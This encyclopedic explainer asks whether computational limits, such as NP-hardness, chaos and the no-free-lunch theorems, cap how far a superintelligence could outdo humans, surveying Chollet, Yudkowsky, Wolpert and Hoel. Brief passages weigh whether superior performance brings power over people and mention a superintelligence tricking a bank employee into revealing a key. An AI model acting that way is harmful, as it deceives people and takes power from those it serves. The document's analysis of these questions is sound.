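# Do computational limits bound how far a superhuman AI could outsmart humans?

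## The question and the three kinds of limit

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that reasons far better than people do in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Most writing on the subject is about whether and when anyone will build a superintelligence. A separate question is how much more such an AI could achieve in the world than people can, and how far it could outdo people who opposed it.

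An old picture suggests that it could achieve almost anything. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every body. For such an intellect nothing about the future would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, count this picture among the reasons why people assume that a superintelligence could vastly outperform humans at virtually everything. Sceptics answer with an argument in four steps:

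1. There are limits on what a reasoner can learn, compute or predict.
2. These limits bind every reasoner, human or machine.
3. Humans already perform close to the limits in the matters that count.
4. So a superhuman AI would have only a small advantage over humans.

Few people dispute that limits exist, or that they apply to machines as well as people. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty such results, most of them proved. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) examines two limits. Any sufficiently rich formal system contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it, and forecasts of unstable systems fail after a finite time. The paper argues that both limits "persist regardless of scale or implementation".

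A separate claim is that humans are already near the limits. Its clearest recent defence is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, where speed matters a great deal. But they think that in many other areas chance prevents the error rate from falling below some minimum, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the argument but grants that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving and coding.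 *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will.

That dispute is about evidence, and it matters most because the sceptical argument depends almost entirely on how close humans already are to the limits. A limit can bind everyone while some reasoners are far below it and others close to it. Neither a bicycle nor a spacecraft can outrun light, but the spacecraft is still much faster. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates this with a parable about two nematode worms, each with 302 neurons, who debate whether a creature with many more neurons could do much that worms cannot. One worm argues that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would bring ever smaller gains. The worm is right about mazes but wrong about what larger brains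 can do, as a week later human builders flatten the worms' compost heap to put up townhouses.

### Three kinds of limit

No method is best on every problem. People who lose their keys look first in coat pockets and by the front door, because keys usually turn up there. That habit would do no better than any other order of search if keys landed in random places, and it would do worse if someone who knew the habit had hidden them. The no-free-lunch theorems make this observation exact. All search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

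Other problems need too much computation, even when no information is missing. Suppose a courier with a perfect map wants the shortest round trip to deliver ten parcels. There are about 3.6 million orders in which to visit the addresses, and a computer that checks a billion orders a second can check them all in a few thousandths of a second. With twenty parcels there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the same computer needs 77 years to check them all.

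A coin toss, by contrast, is hard to predict because information is missing. Someone who calls heads while the coin is in the air knows nothing useful except the odds, and another hour of thought would not improve the call. They would need a precise measurement of how the coin left the thumb. Forecasting the weather more than about ten days ahead is similar, because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

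Brcic and Yampolskiy have roughly corresponding categories, which they call induction, intractability and indistinguishability. Keeping the three apart is useful in practice because they have different remedies. Knowing the household helps with lost keys, a faster computer or a cleverer method helps with the parcels, and only better measurement or control of the coin helps with the toss.

Other limits belong to none of these groups. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information, and the time that experiments on living things or economies require. The purely physical limits add little to the sceptic's case, because brains are far from reaching them. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital components could exchange signals about two million times faster than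 neurons do.

### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists rate a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, *n*, which might be the number of parcels or the number of names to sort. A method that takes *n*² steps takes four times as long when *n* doubles. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long each time *n* increases by one. The second method runs in "exponential time", meaning that its running time multiplies by a fixed factor with each added unit of size. At a billion steps a second, the two methods compare as follows:

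| Problem size *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

If a method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine can handle a problem only about ten units larger, such as 60 instead of 50. The computational version of the sceptical argument, which Gwern spells out in order to attack it, draws its appeal from this small gain. According to the argument, if most of the tasks that matter take exponential time, the best agent in the world solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, and collects only slightly larger rewards.

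Whether a task is of that sort depends on every method that could solve it, including those nobody has found. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For example, filling in a large sudoku may take a lot of work, but checking a completed grid is easy. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which remains open, asks whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that whatever is easy to check is also easy to solve.

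Most specialists expect the answer to be no. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that a proof is so hard to find because it would have to rule out infinitely many algorithms, including strange ones that do not search for a solution.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for all of NP. The courier's problem, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. So is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some way of setting *n* true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts.

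Not all NP-hard problems take exponential time, though many writers on AI have concluded that they do. A formal version of that belief, the exponential time hypothesis, concerned the worst-case time needed to solve SAT (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described the model's algorithm as solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT that is still NP-hard, in time that scales roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). This running time is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than any exponential rate.

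The number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial. For a formula with 1,000 variables, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 380, but the number of steps still has more than 160 digits. The refutation does not show that P equals NP, and Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that it provides no practical shortcut for every difficult problem. But it removes a lower limit on difficulty that many people had taken for granted.

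All of these statements concern the worst case, the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, the typical inputs that an agent meets, can be far easier. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, takes about *n*² steps on the hardest lists, but programmers use it because it is usually faster than algorithms with better worst-case guarantees. Travelling-salesman solvers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, far too many to check every possible route. Fortnow calls the present situation "Optiland", in which people get most of the benefits that P = NP would bring while their secret codes stay secure. Typical cases are not always easy, though. Cryptographers design codes so that an ordinary key is hard to find, and an opponent who can choose the problem may choose a hard one.

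### Headroom and ceilings

A task's ceiling is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. Its headroom is the gap between that ceiling and the best human performance.

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a task may offer little headroom above human performance. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do it well. Tic-tac-toe is easy enough that a careful child can force a draw even against a superintelligence. Weather forecasting is hard enough that detailed forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and there is a limit to how far even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster could extend that range. A sceptic therefore has to show, for each task, that one of these two conditions holds. Neither holds for chess, where perfect play sets a ceiling but computers that beat every human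 player have shown that humans were well below it.

A claim that humans are "near the limit" also needs to specify a measure, because the apparent headroom depends on it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares measuring a system by the percentage of answers it gets right with measuring it by how long it runs between mistakes. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right makes an error about once in 100 steps, and one that gets 99.99 per cent right makes an error about once in 10,000. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but the second runs about a hundred times longer between errors. In a 1,000-step job that must be free of errors, the first would almost certainly fail, while the second would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

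Real systems may also stop well short of the ceiling. Ord lists several possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, and the available training data. Each would limit the performance of a particular kind of machine, without showing that better performance at the task is impossible.

### Three ways to be smarter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways an AI could be "far better at reasoning" than humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now, and it does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three to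 ways a baker might improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks the three forms suit different tasks at first but can achieve the same things in the long run, because any of them could eventually build the others.

The limits affect each form of superintelligence differently. Bostrom estimates that digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons. On a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, that speedup raises the largest *n* solvable in a given time by only about 23. A collective of ten million members who divide the search among them gains no more than that, but it can also place observers in more locations and so collect information that a single fast thinker would lack. Quality is the hardest form to bound, because a better reasoner may find a method that avoids the exponential search.

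### Omniscience, performance and power

People in this debate often make three claims together, but the evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. The mildest claim, that an AI cannot be omniscient, is hardly disputed. Even Genewein and colleagues, who think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge and could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. But Genewein and colleagues also observe that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

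A stronger claim, about headroom, is that an AI cannot be much better than humans at a given task. Whether this is true can vary by task, and it also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people. Genewein and colleagues allow their human experts only 2010 technology, because better tools would keep raising the standard for comparison. Both sides could be right about their own comparison.

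The strongest claim is that an AI could not gain much power by being better, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. Outperforming humans does not show whether an AI would gain such power. Chess programs play far better than any human but control nothing outside the board. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but still expect people to be able to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. However, even a narrow lead can bring a large advantage when the winner takes most of the prize or when gains accumulate. Gwern gives the example of an investor who beats the market by one per cent a year. After fifty years, that investor would have roughly 60 per cent more money than someone who matched the market over the same period.

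## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove, and what they leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems cited in arguments about AI concern learning and search. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved an equivalent result for methods that search a set of options for the best one. The critics discussed below accept the proofs but doubt that the theorems matter much in the actual world, where some patterns are far more common than others.

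### Three boxes

A small example shows how both theorems work. Suppose there are three closed boxes, A, B and C, and each either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. Ann always opens the boxes in the order A, B, C, and Carl always in the order C, A, B. The table gives the number of boxes each opens before finding a prize.

| A | B | C | Ann's tries | Carl's tries |
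|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann and Carl do well on different rows, but their totals match. Each succeeds on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, and on the third in one, and fails in the remaining one. After *m* tries, each has found a prize in 1 − 2^(−*m*) of the arrangements, which is half after one try, three quarters after two, and seven eighths after three.

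A cleverer searcher, who used the contents of the opened boxes to choose the next one, would have the same record. Whatever those boxes contain, exactly half of the remaining possible arrangements have a prize in any given unopened box, so each new box has an even chance of holding a prize however the searcher picks it.

Learning fails for the same reason. Someone who opens A and B and finds two prizes may infer that C holds one too. Two arrangements fit that evidence, and the guess is right in only one. The opposite guess, that C is empty, does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version with three breakfasts of oatmeal, each tasty or not. There are 128 possible rules for predicting whether each bowl will be tasty from the bowls before it. Across the eight possible histories, every rule makes no mistakes in one, one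 mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

### The general theorems and their conditions

The search theorem extends this counting to any finite problem. Suppose there are *N* inputs, each with *V* possible values. A function assigns a value to every input, like one row of the table, so there are *V*^*N* functions. Take any search method and any sequence of *m* values it might observe. The method always starts at the same input. The first value determines which input it tries second, the first two values determine which it tries third, and so on. The sequence therefore fixes the function at exactly *m* inputs and leaves the other *N* − *m* free, so exactly *V*^(*N* − *m*) functions produce it.

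Every method produces a given sequence of values in the same number of arrangements, so any score that depends only on those values has the same average over all arrangements, whichever method is used. With three boxes and two tries, each of the four possible sequences comes from exactly two arrangements, whether Ann or Carl is searching.

Some consequences sound absurd. A method that always moves uphill is no better, on this average, at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill. Cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Wolpert showed that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst, performs just as well on average.

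The theorems hold only if the possible inputs and values are finite in number, as they always are on a digital computer, and every function counts equally. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries, so repeating a try doesn't affect a method's result. They also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the score of a partial solution to rule out whole groups of options without trying them. The learning theorem covers only errors on cases outside the training data, and it needs a suitable scoring rule, such as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) notes that methods can differ in average performance under other rules, such as squared error. If box C is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, so a method that guesses 0.5 does better even when there are no patterns to learn.

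Two of these conditions matter for comparing people and machines. The search theorem compares methods after the same number of tries, so it doesn't limit the advantage of a machine that makes a million tries while a person makes one. Wolpert and Macready state that their results don't cover measures such as clock time. The theorem also applies only to a searcher that learns about a problem by trying inputs and observing values, not to one that can read the problem's rules and reason about them.

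The most important condition is that every function gets equal weight. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that if *n* of the *N* inputs are winners and every placement is equally likely, a search takes an average of (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) tries to find one. With one winner among a million inputs, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average. Nothing learned from earlier tries would help, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that giving every possibility equal weight in effect assumes that learning is impossible.

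### Chollet's argument against general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, applied the theorem to AI in a 2017 essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people could design a better AI, which could do the same in turn, until machines far surpassed humans. He thought this idea treated intelligence as something a brain could have apart from any environment. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the theorem establishes this, since no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, octopuses are good at being octopuses, humans at being human, and the AI systems of the time at very narrow tasks, such as playing Go.

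In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, Scott Aaronson called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial, because it rules out only beating brute-force search on random problems. He was responding to an essay that drew conclusions from the theorem about the limits of AI, which he called "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the rest of the essay, which also argued that most intelligence resides in culture and that extremely intelligent people seldom achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. But he thought that nothing in it came near the standard that computer scientists set for showing something to be impossible.

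Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. He objected that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one, and that science already accelerates because people use its results to build better tools. Barak did not discuss the theorem, but neither advantage conflicts with it, because it compares methods only when they have made equal numbers of tries.

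Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the most detailed answer to the theorem itself in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes Chollet's essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky accepted that no method does well in every possible world, but argued that some methods are far more general than others in any world that has patterns. He illustrated this with sequences of coin flips.

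### Four ways to predict a coin

The no-free-lunch average treats every possible sequence of outcomes as equally likely. A predictor that made this assumption about a coin, which may or may not be fair, would still put the chance of heads at 50 per cent after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads and then a tail would be exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. No pattern in the earlier flips could change its prediction.

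Laplace's rule of succession instead assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of heads, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2). Before any flips, that is one half. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. A predictor using this rule can learn that the coin favours heads or tails without assuming either in advance.

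As the theorem requires, this ability comes with worse predictions on some other sequences. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, like the three boxes, and a predictor with no inductive bias gives each a probability of 1/8. Laplace's rule gives three heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/4. It also gives three tails 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. So it does better than the unbiased predictor on two sequences and worse on six.

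Over a longer run, though, a predictor biased towards regular coins, such as Laplace's rule, loses far less in a random world than it gains in a regular one. If 1,000 flips contain 500 heads in no particular order, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about 1/25 of the probability that the unbiased predictor does. If all 1,000 flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,001, while the unbiased predictor gives it about 1 in 10^301.

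People can find patterns that Laplace's rule cannot detect. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule only counts heads, so its estimate of the chance of heads approaches one-third for every flip. A person soon sees the cycle and predicts each flip with near certainty. The table compares four predictors on two sequences, including one that uses only the fact that a certain coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time.

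| Predictor | Chance of heads after 1,000 heads | Chance of heads after "heads, tails, tails" four times |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all sequences as equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 99.9% | 36% |
| A person | Near 100% | Near 100% |

Yudkowsky places one more method, Solomonoff induction, above the person. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Given enough data, this method can learn any pattern that a short program can generate, including many that no human would spot.

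Solomonoff induction shows that a more general kind of pattern-finding than the human kind is possible in principle. No computer can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, so it leaves open how much better than people a real machine could be.

### The comparison with other animals

If Chollet's argument worked against machines, it would also work against people. Averaged over every possible problem, humans and octopuses both do no better than random guessing. Yet humans can do things that octopuses can't, such as travel to the Moon. Since the theorem allows a gap that large between two animals, it also allows one between machines and humans. Yudkowsky makes the same point in response to Chollet's complaint that believers in an intelligence explosion see intelligence as a kind of superpower. He says that "superpower" is a good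 description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

Chollet's partial answer was that humans are more specialised than they seem. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because human brains have built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's movement control may be that narrow, or may just adapt slowly. But people using their whole intelligence have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never had to do, and he expected that they could also learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. The thought experiment is evidence that evolution fitted some parts of the brain to the human body, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate learning, the ability that matters in science or strategy.

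The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, so it can't show how well human minds fit this one. It therefore doesn't support another reply that a defender of Chollet could make, that humans are better than octopuses because human biases suit our world, and that these biases already suit it about as well as any could. That reply is coherent, and it would explain why people outdo animals while machines could not outdo people.

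### Wolpert's defence of the theorems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees with critics that real-world problems need not be uniformly distributed, and writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution. He rejects the common inference that the theorems can therefore be dismissed. The distribution could depart from uniformity in countless ways, and for every departure that favours one method, another favours its rival. Methods also perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions of problems, not just over the problems themselves. So knowing only that the world has structure does not justify any particular method, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it in.

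On this view, Solomonoff induction does not escape the theorems, because its preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world. Even cross-validation, which hardly any scientist would give up, depends on an assumption that Wolpert says nobody has managed to state formally.

This is hard to answer as a point about justification. It is a mathematical version of David Hume's eighteenth-century question of how anyone could show, without arguing in a circle, that the future will resemble the past. But it applies to human science as much as to machines. We can compare the two without justifying either one's assumptions from nothing, because the comparison depends on whose assumptions fit the world better, which is a question of fact.

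Wolpert and Macready calculate a method's expected performance by multiplying its result on each possible problem by the probability of meeting that problem, then adding up the products. They describe this performance as depending on how well the method is "aligned" with the world. Travelling-salesman programs, for instance, do well because years of research have aligned them with the routes people want to plan. If all problems are equally likely, every method is equally well aligned. Otherwise, one method may be far better aligned than another, and the theorem doesn't limit the difference.

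### How little structure breaks the tie

According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all methods that never revisit an input perform equally over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. In the box example, if one arrangement is possible, so is every other arrangement with the same number of prizes.

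The set of arrangements with exactly one prize, in any box, is closed, so no search order is best for it. Suppose instead that whoever fills the boxes always starts from the left, so the only possibilities are a prize in A, prizes in A and B, or prizes in all three. This set is not closed, since it includes a lone prize in A but not a lone prize in C. Ann, who opens A first, always finds a prize on her first try, while someone who works from right to left needs two tries on average.

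Closed sets are rare. The eight arrangements can form 255 non-empty sets. A closed set contains all or none of the arrangements with no prizes, all or none of those with one prize, and likewise for two and three. That gives four yes-or-no choices and, leaving out the empty set, 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, or about 6 per cent of the 255. With four boxes, the proportion falls to 31 out of 65,535. Igel and Toussaint proved the general formula behind these numbers in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* and concluded that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets.

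This count has the same weakness as the original theorem, though. It gives every set of problems equal weight, and the rare sets might be the ones people meet. Igel and Toussaint recognised this and added an argument about real problems. In most practical problems, some inputs are neighbours, and their results differ by less than the maximum possible. An oven at 180 degrees bakes much the same cake as an oven at 181. Randomly shuffling which temperature produces which cake would eventually put a perfect cake next to a burnt one, so a set of realistic ovens is not closed under permutation. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) builds on this idea, proving that under certain conditions, if nearby solutions tend to be of similar quality, searching near good solutions beats searching blindly.

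Breaking the tie does not guarantee a big advantage. Igel and Toussaint write that it ensures only the possibility of a small benefit, a "free appetizer". *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) compares search algorithms on restricted sets of very small binary functions and finds groups of algorithms that differ in efficiency. This supports the view that a little structure is enough to make some methods more efficient than others, but results on such small functions don't show how large the differences are in practice.

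### Training against an opponent

The standard theorems cover a single searcher working on a problem with no opponent, whereas outsmarting someone involves an opponent. Wolpert and Macready themselves found an exception for such contests in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). They studied self-play, in which a program plays practice games to produce a champion that then faces an opponent. They proved that some ways of preparing are better than others even when every possible game counts equally.

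In their example, the champion has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. Every combination pays the champion either 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible games. The opponent will choose the most damaging reply, so a move is worth only its lowest payoff. While practicing, the champion has tried each move once, against one reply. Move 1 paid 1/2 and move 2 paid 1. Move 1 is therefore worth 1/2, whatever its untested reply would pay. Move 2 is worth either 1/2 or 1, depending on its untested reply, and averages 3/4 over the four games that fit the evidence. The champion should therefore choose move 2, even without assuming anything about which games are likely.

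The usual tie does not hold because the champion's score depends on its worst outcome and not only on the payoffs it has seen. One bad reply is enough to rule out a move, so practice gives the champion useful information about the contest even in a world without patterns. Practice also lets the champion stop testing a move once a reply to it has produced a worse outcome than another move's known worst case, since further tests would waste time.

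The gains in these examples are modest. A champion that chose its move at random would average 5/8, while the best choice averages 3/4. In a second example, the champion has many possible moves and can test only as many combinations of move and reply as there are replies to a single move. Its guaranteed payoff is about 37 per cent higher than with no practice if it tests every reply to one move, but it gains hardly anything if it tests one reply to each of many moves.

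The result does not require a perfect opponent. Wolpert and Macready also considered opponents that know only a quarter, half or three quarters of the payoffs, and in their small example move 2 led move 1 by the same 1/4 each time. This lead depends on picking a champion. In ordinary biological evolution, where species adapt to one another and nobody picks a champion for a final contest, the no-free-lunch result still holds. In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) later found another case in which some methods are better than others.

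Yudkowsky cites a much larger practical success, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go far better than any human in three days of self-play, without studying human games. Most of that success probably has little to do with the theorem about self-play, because Go has patterns that a program can learn. Self-play also needs practice games with the same rules and payoffs as the real contest, which are easy to arrange for Go but much harder for a war or an election.

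### A shared preference for simplicity

If success depends on matching the world's structure, it matters how much structure there is and whether one learner can exploit it across many subjects. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short description, since fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But in most of the real tables and image collections they tried, Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels to well below their original size.

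They then looked for the same preference in neural networks. In one experiment they took tables of data on, for example, advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on the images. Designers build such networks on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for a table. The networks still predicted unseen cases well, and a mathematical bound based on their preference for simple solutions accounted for most of their success.

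Language models showed a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas of different lengths and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Untrained copies of the older model GPT-2, with random settings, also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones, so the bias may not come only from the training text.

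The team also disputed that each problem needs an expert to choose a suitable method. They calculated that a program could pick the best of 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 examples, and that the chosen model's error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They also combined a small image network, which did well on small datasets, with a large one that did well on big datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination worked well on both. They concluded that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models.

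That verdict is a fair answer to Chollet, but Wolpert's point about assumptions still applies. The calculation about 100 million models, for example, assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. The experiments also cover a limited range of data, and a preference for simplicity does not make a network good at everything. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at some simple problems with a nested structure, partly because a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input.

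### The need for a suitable bias

One lesson of the theorems still holds despite all these replies. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, no learner that works from data alone can be universal, so every such learner must have an inductive bias. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, but it doesn't imply that an agent must keep one bias for life. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, so the same algorithm can work with different assumptions on different tasks.

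A bias that suits our world may also fail in another. Yudkowsky concedes that human reasoning works on the Moon only because the Moon resembles the Earth in the ways that matter. For example, an electron's charge stays the same from one measurement to the next in both places. Humans and any machine that learns as they do would be helpless in a universe without such regularities.

A few real problems come close to the patternless world of the theorem, usually because someone designed them that way. A well-run bank, for example, chooses its secret keys at random so that every key is equally likely. If the only way to attack is to try keys one at a time, a superintelligence needs as many guesses on average as anyone else. But it could still guess faster, look for a weakness in the code, or trick an employee into revealing the key.

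A sceptic would need a different theorem to show that machines are limited more generally, and it would have to apply to worlds with patterns. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, calls the existing theorems uninteresting for this purpose because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment. Performing well in almost every environment would be enough. But the post raises the possibility that a stronger result might still show general intelligence to be very hard to achieve, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has defended a broader principle of that kind.

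## Whether every gain in one ability costs another

In a July 2017 essay, Hoel argued that adapting a brain or a neural network to some problems makes it worse at others. He called this the "No Free Lunch principle" and thought it also held in evolution and engineering. He treated the No Free Lunch theorems as one instance of this wider principle and did not rest his case on them.

Hoel argues mainly by analogy with living things. An organism that was fittest in every environment would have to withstand more heat than the microbes at deep-sea vents, breed faster than any bacterium and hunt better than orcas. We can describe such a creature, but evolution has never produced one, because a change that helps in one environment often does harm in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, so that people can define a superintelligence but not build one. He also expects any mind that does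 fairly well at everything to lose to specialists, which give up some abilities to excel at others.

Hoel also offered evidence from AI. Engineers found it hard to make a network trained on one task do well at another, and in one comparison no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games. This is weak support, because failing to gain a second skill is different from losing one. For example, a chess program's skill at chess is not the reason it cannot drive a car.

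Hoel later republished the essay with a note conceding that single systems could now do very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules. He had also come to expect AI of roughly human generality within his lifetime, but he still stood by the principle and still thought true superintelligence impossible.

### Trade-offs within a budget

In a simple model of the principle, a mind has 20 units of some resource, such as energy or memory, and its score at a task equals the number of units it uses on that task. If it divides them evenly between mathematics and persuasion, it scores 10 at each. It can then gain a point in mathematics only by losing one in persuasion, and a specialist that uses all 20 units on mathematics will beat it at mathematics.

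A mind with 200 units faces the same trade-off. If it divides them evenly, it scores 100 at each task, and a mathematical specialist with 200 units would beat it at mathematics. But it scores ten times as high as the smaller generalist at both tasks, and five times as high as the smaller specialist at its own speciality. Hoel's principle can therefore be true even if a machine outperforms people at everything they do. To rule that out, he needs the further claim that no machine could have a much larger budget than a human brain or use its budget much better.

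*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Hoel and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, uses the comparison with organisms to argue that human civilisation comes fairly close to being the creature Hoel says cannot exist. Tardigrades, which are hardy microscopic animals, would survive disasters that would kill every human. But people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, while tardigrades cannot clear one of people. Humans gained that power without having to beat each species at its own speciality.

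### Kelly's question

Hoel was expanding on Kelly's article in the magazine *Wired*. Kelly compared a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. He also argued that reason must have a limit, and asked what evidence there was that humans had not reached it.

The essay replying to him points out that he gave no positive evidence that we are. Differences between people are some evidence against it. Human brains are all about the same size and use about the same amount of power, yet a few people can do mathematics that most could not learn in a lifetime. So most brains fall well short of what a human brain can do, and it would be surprising if the best brain so far marked the limit for every other kind of machine.

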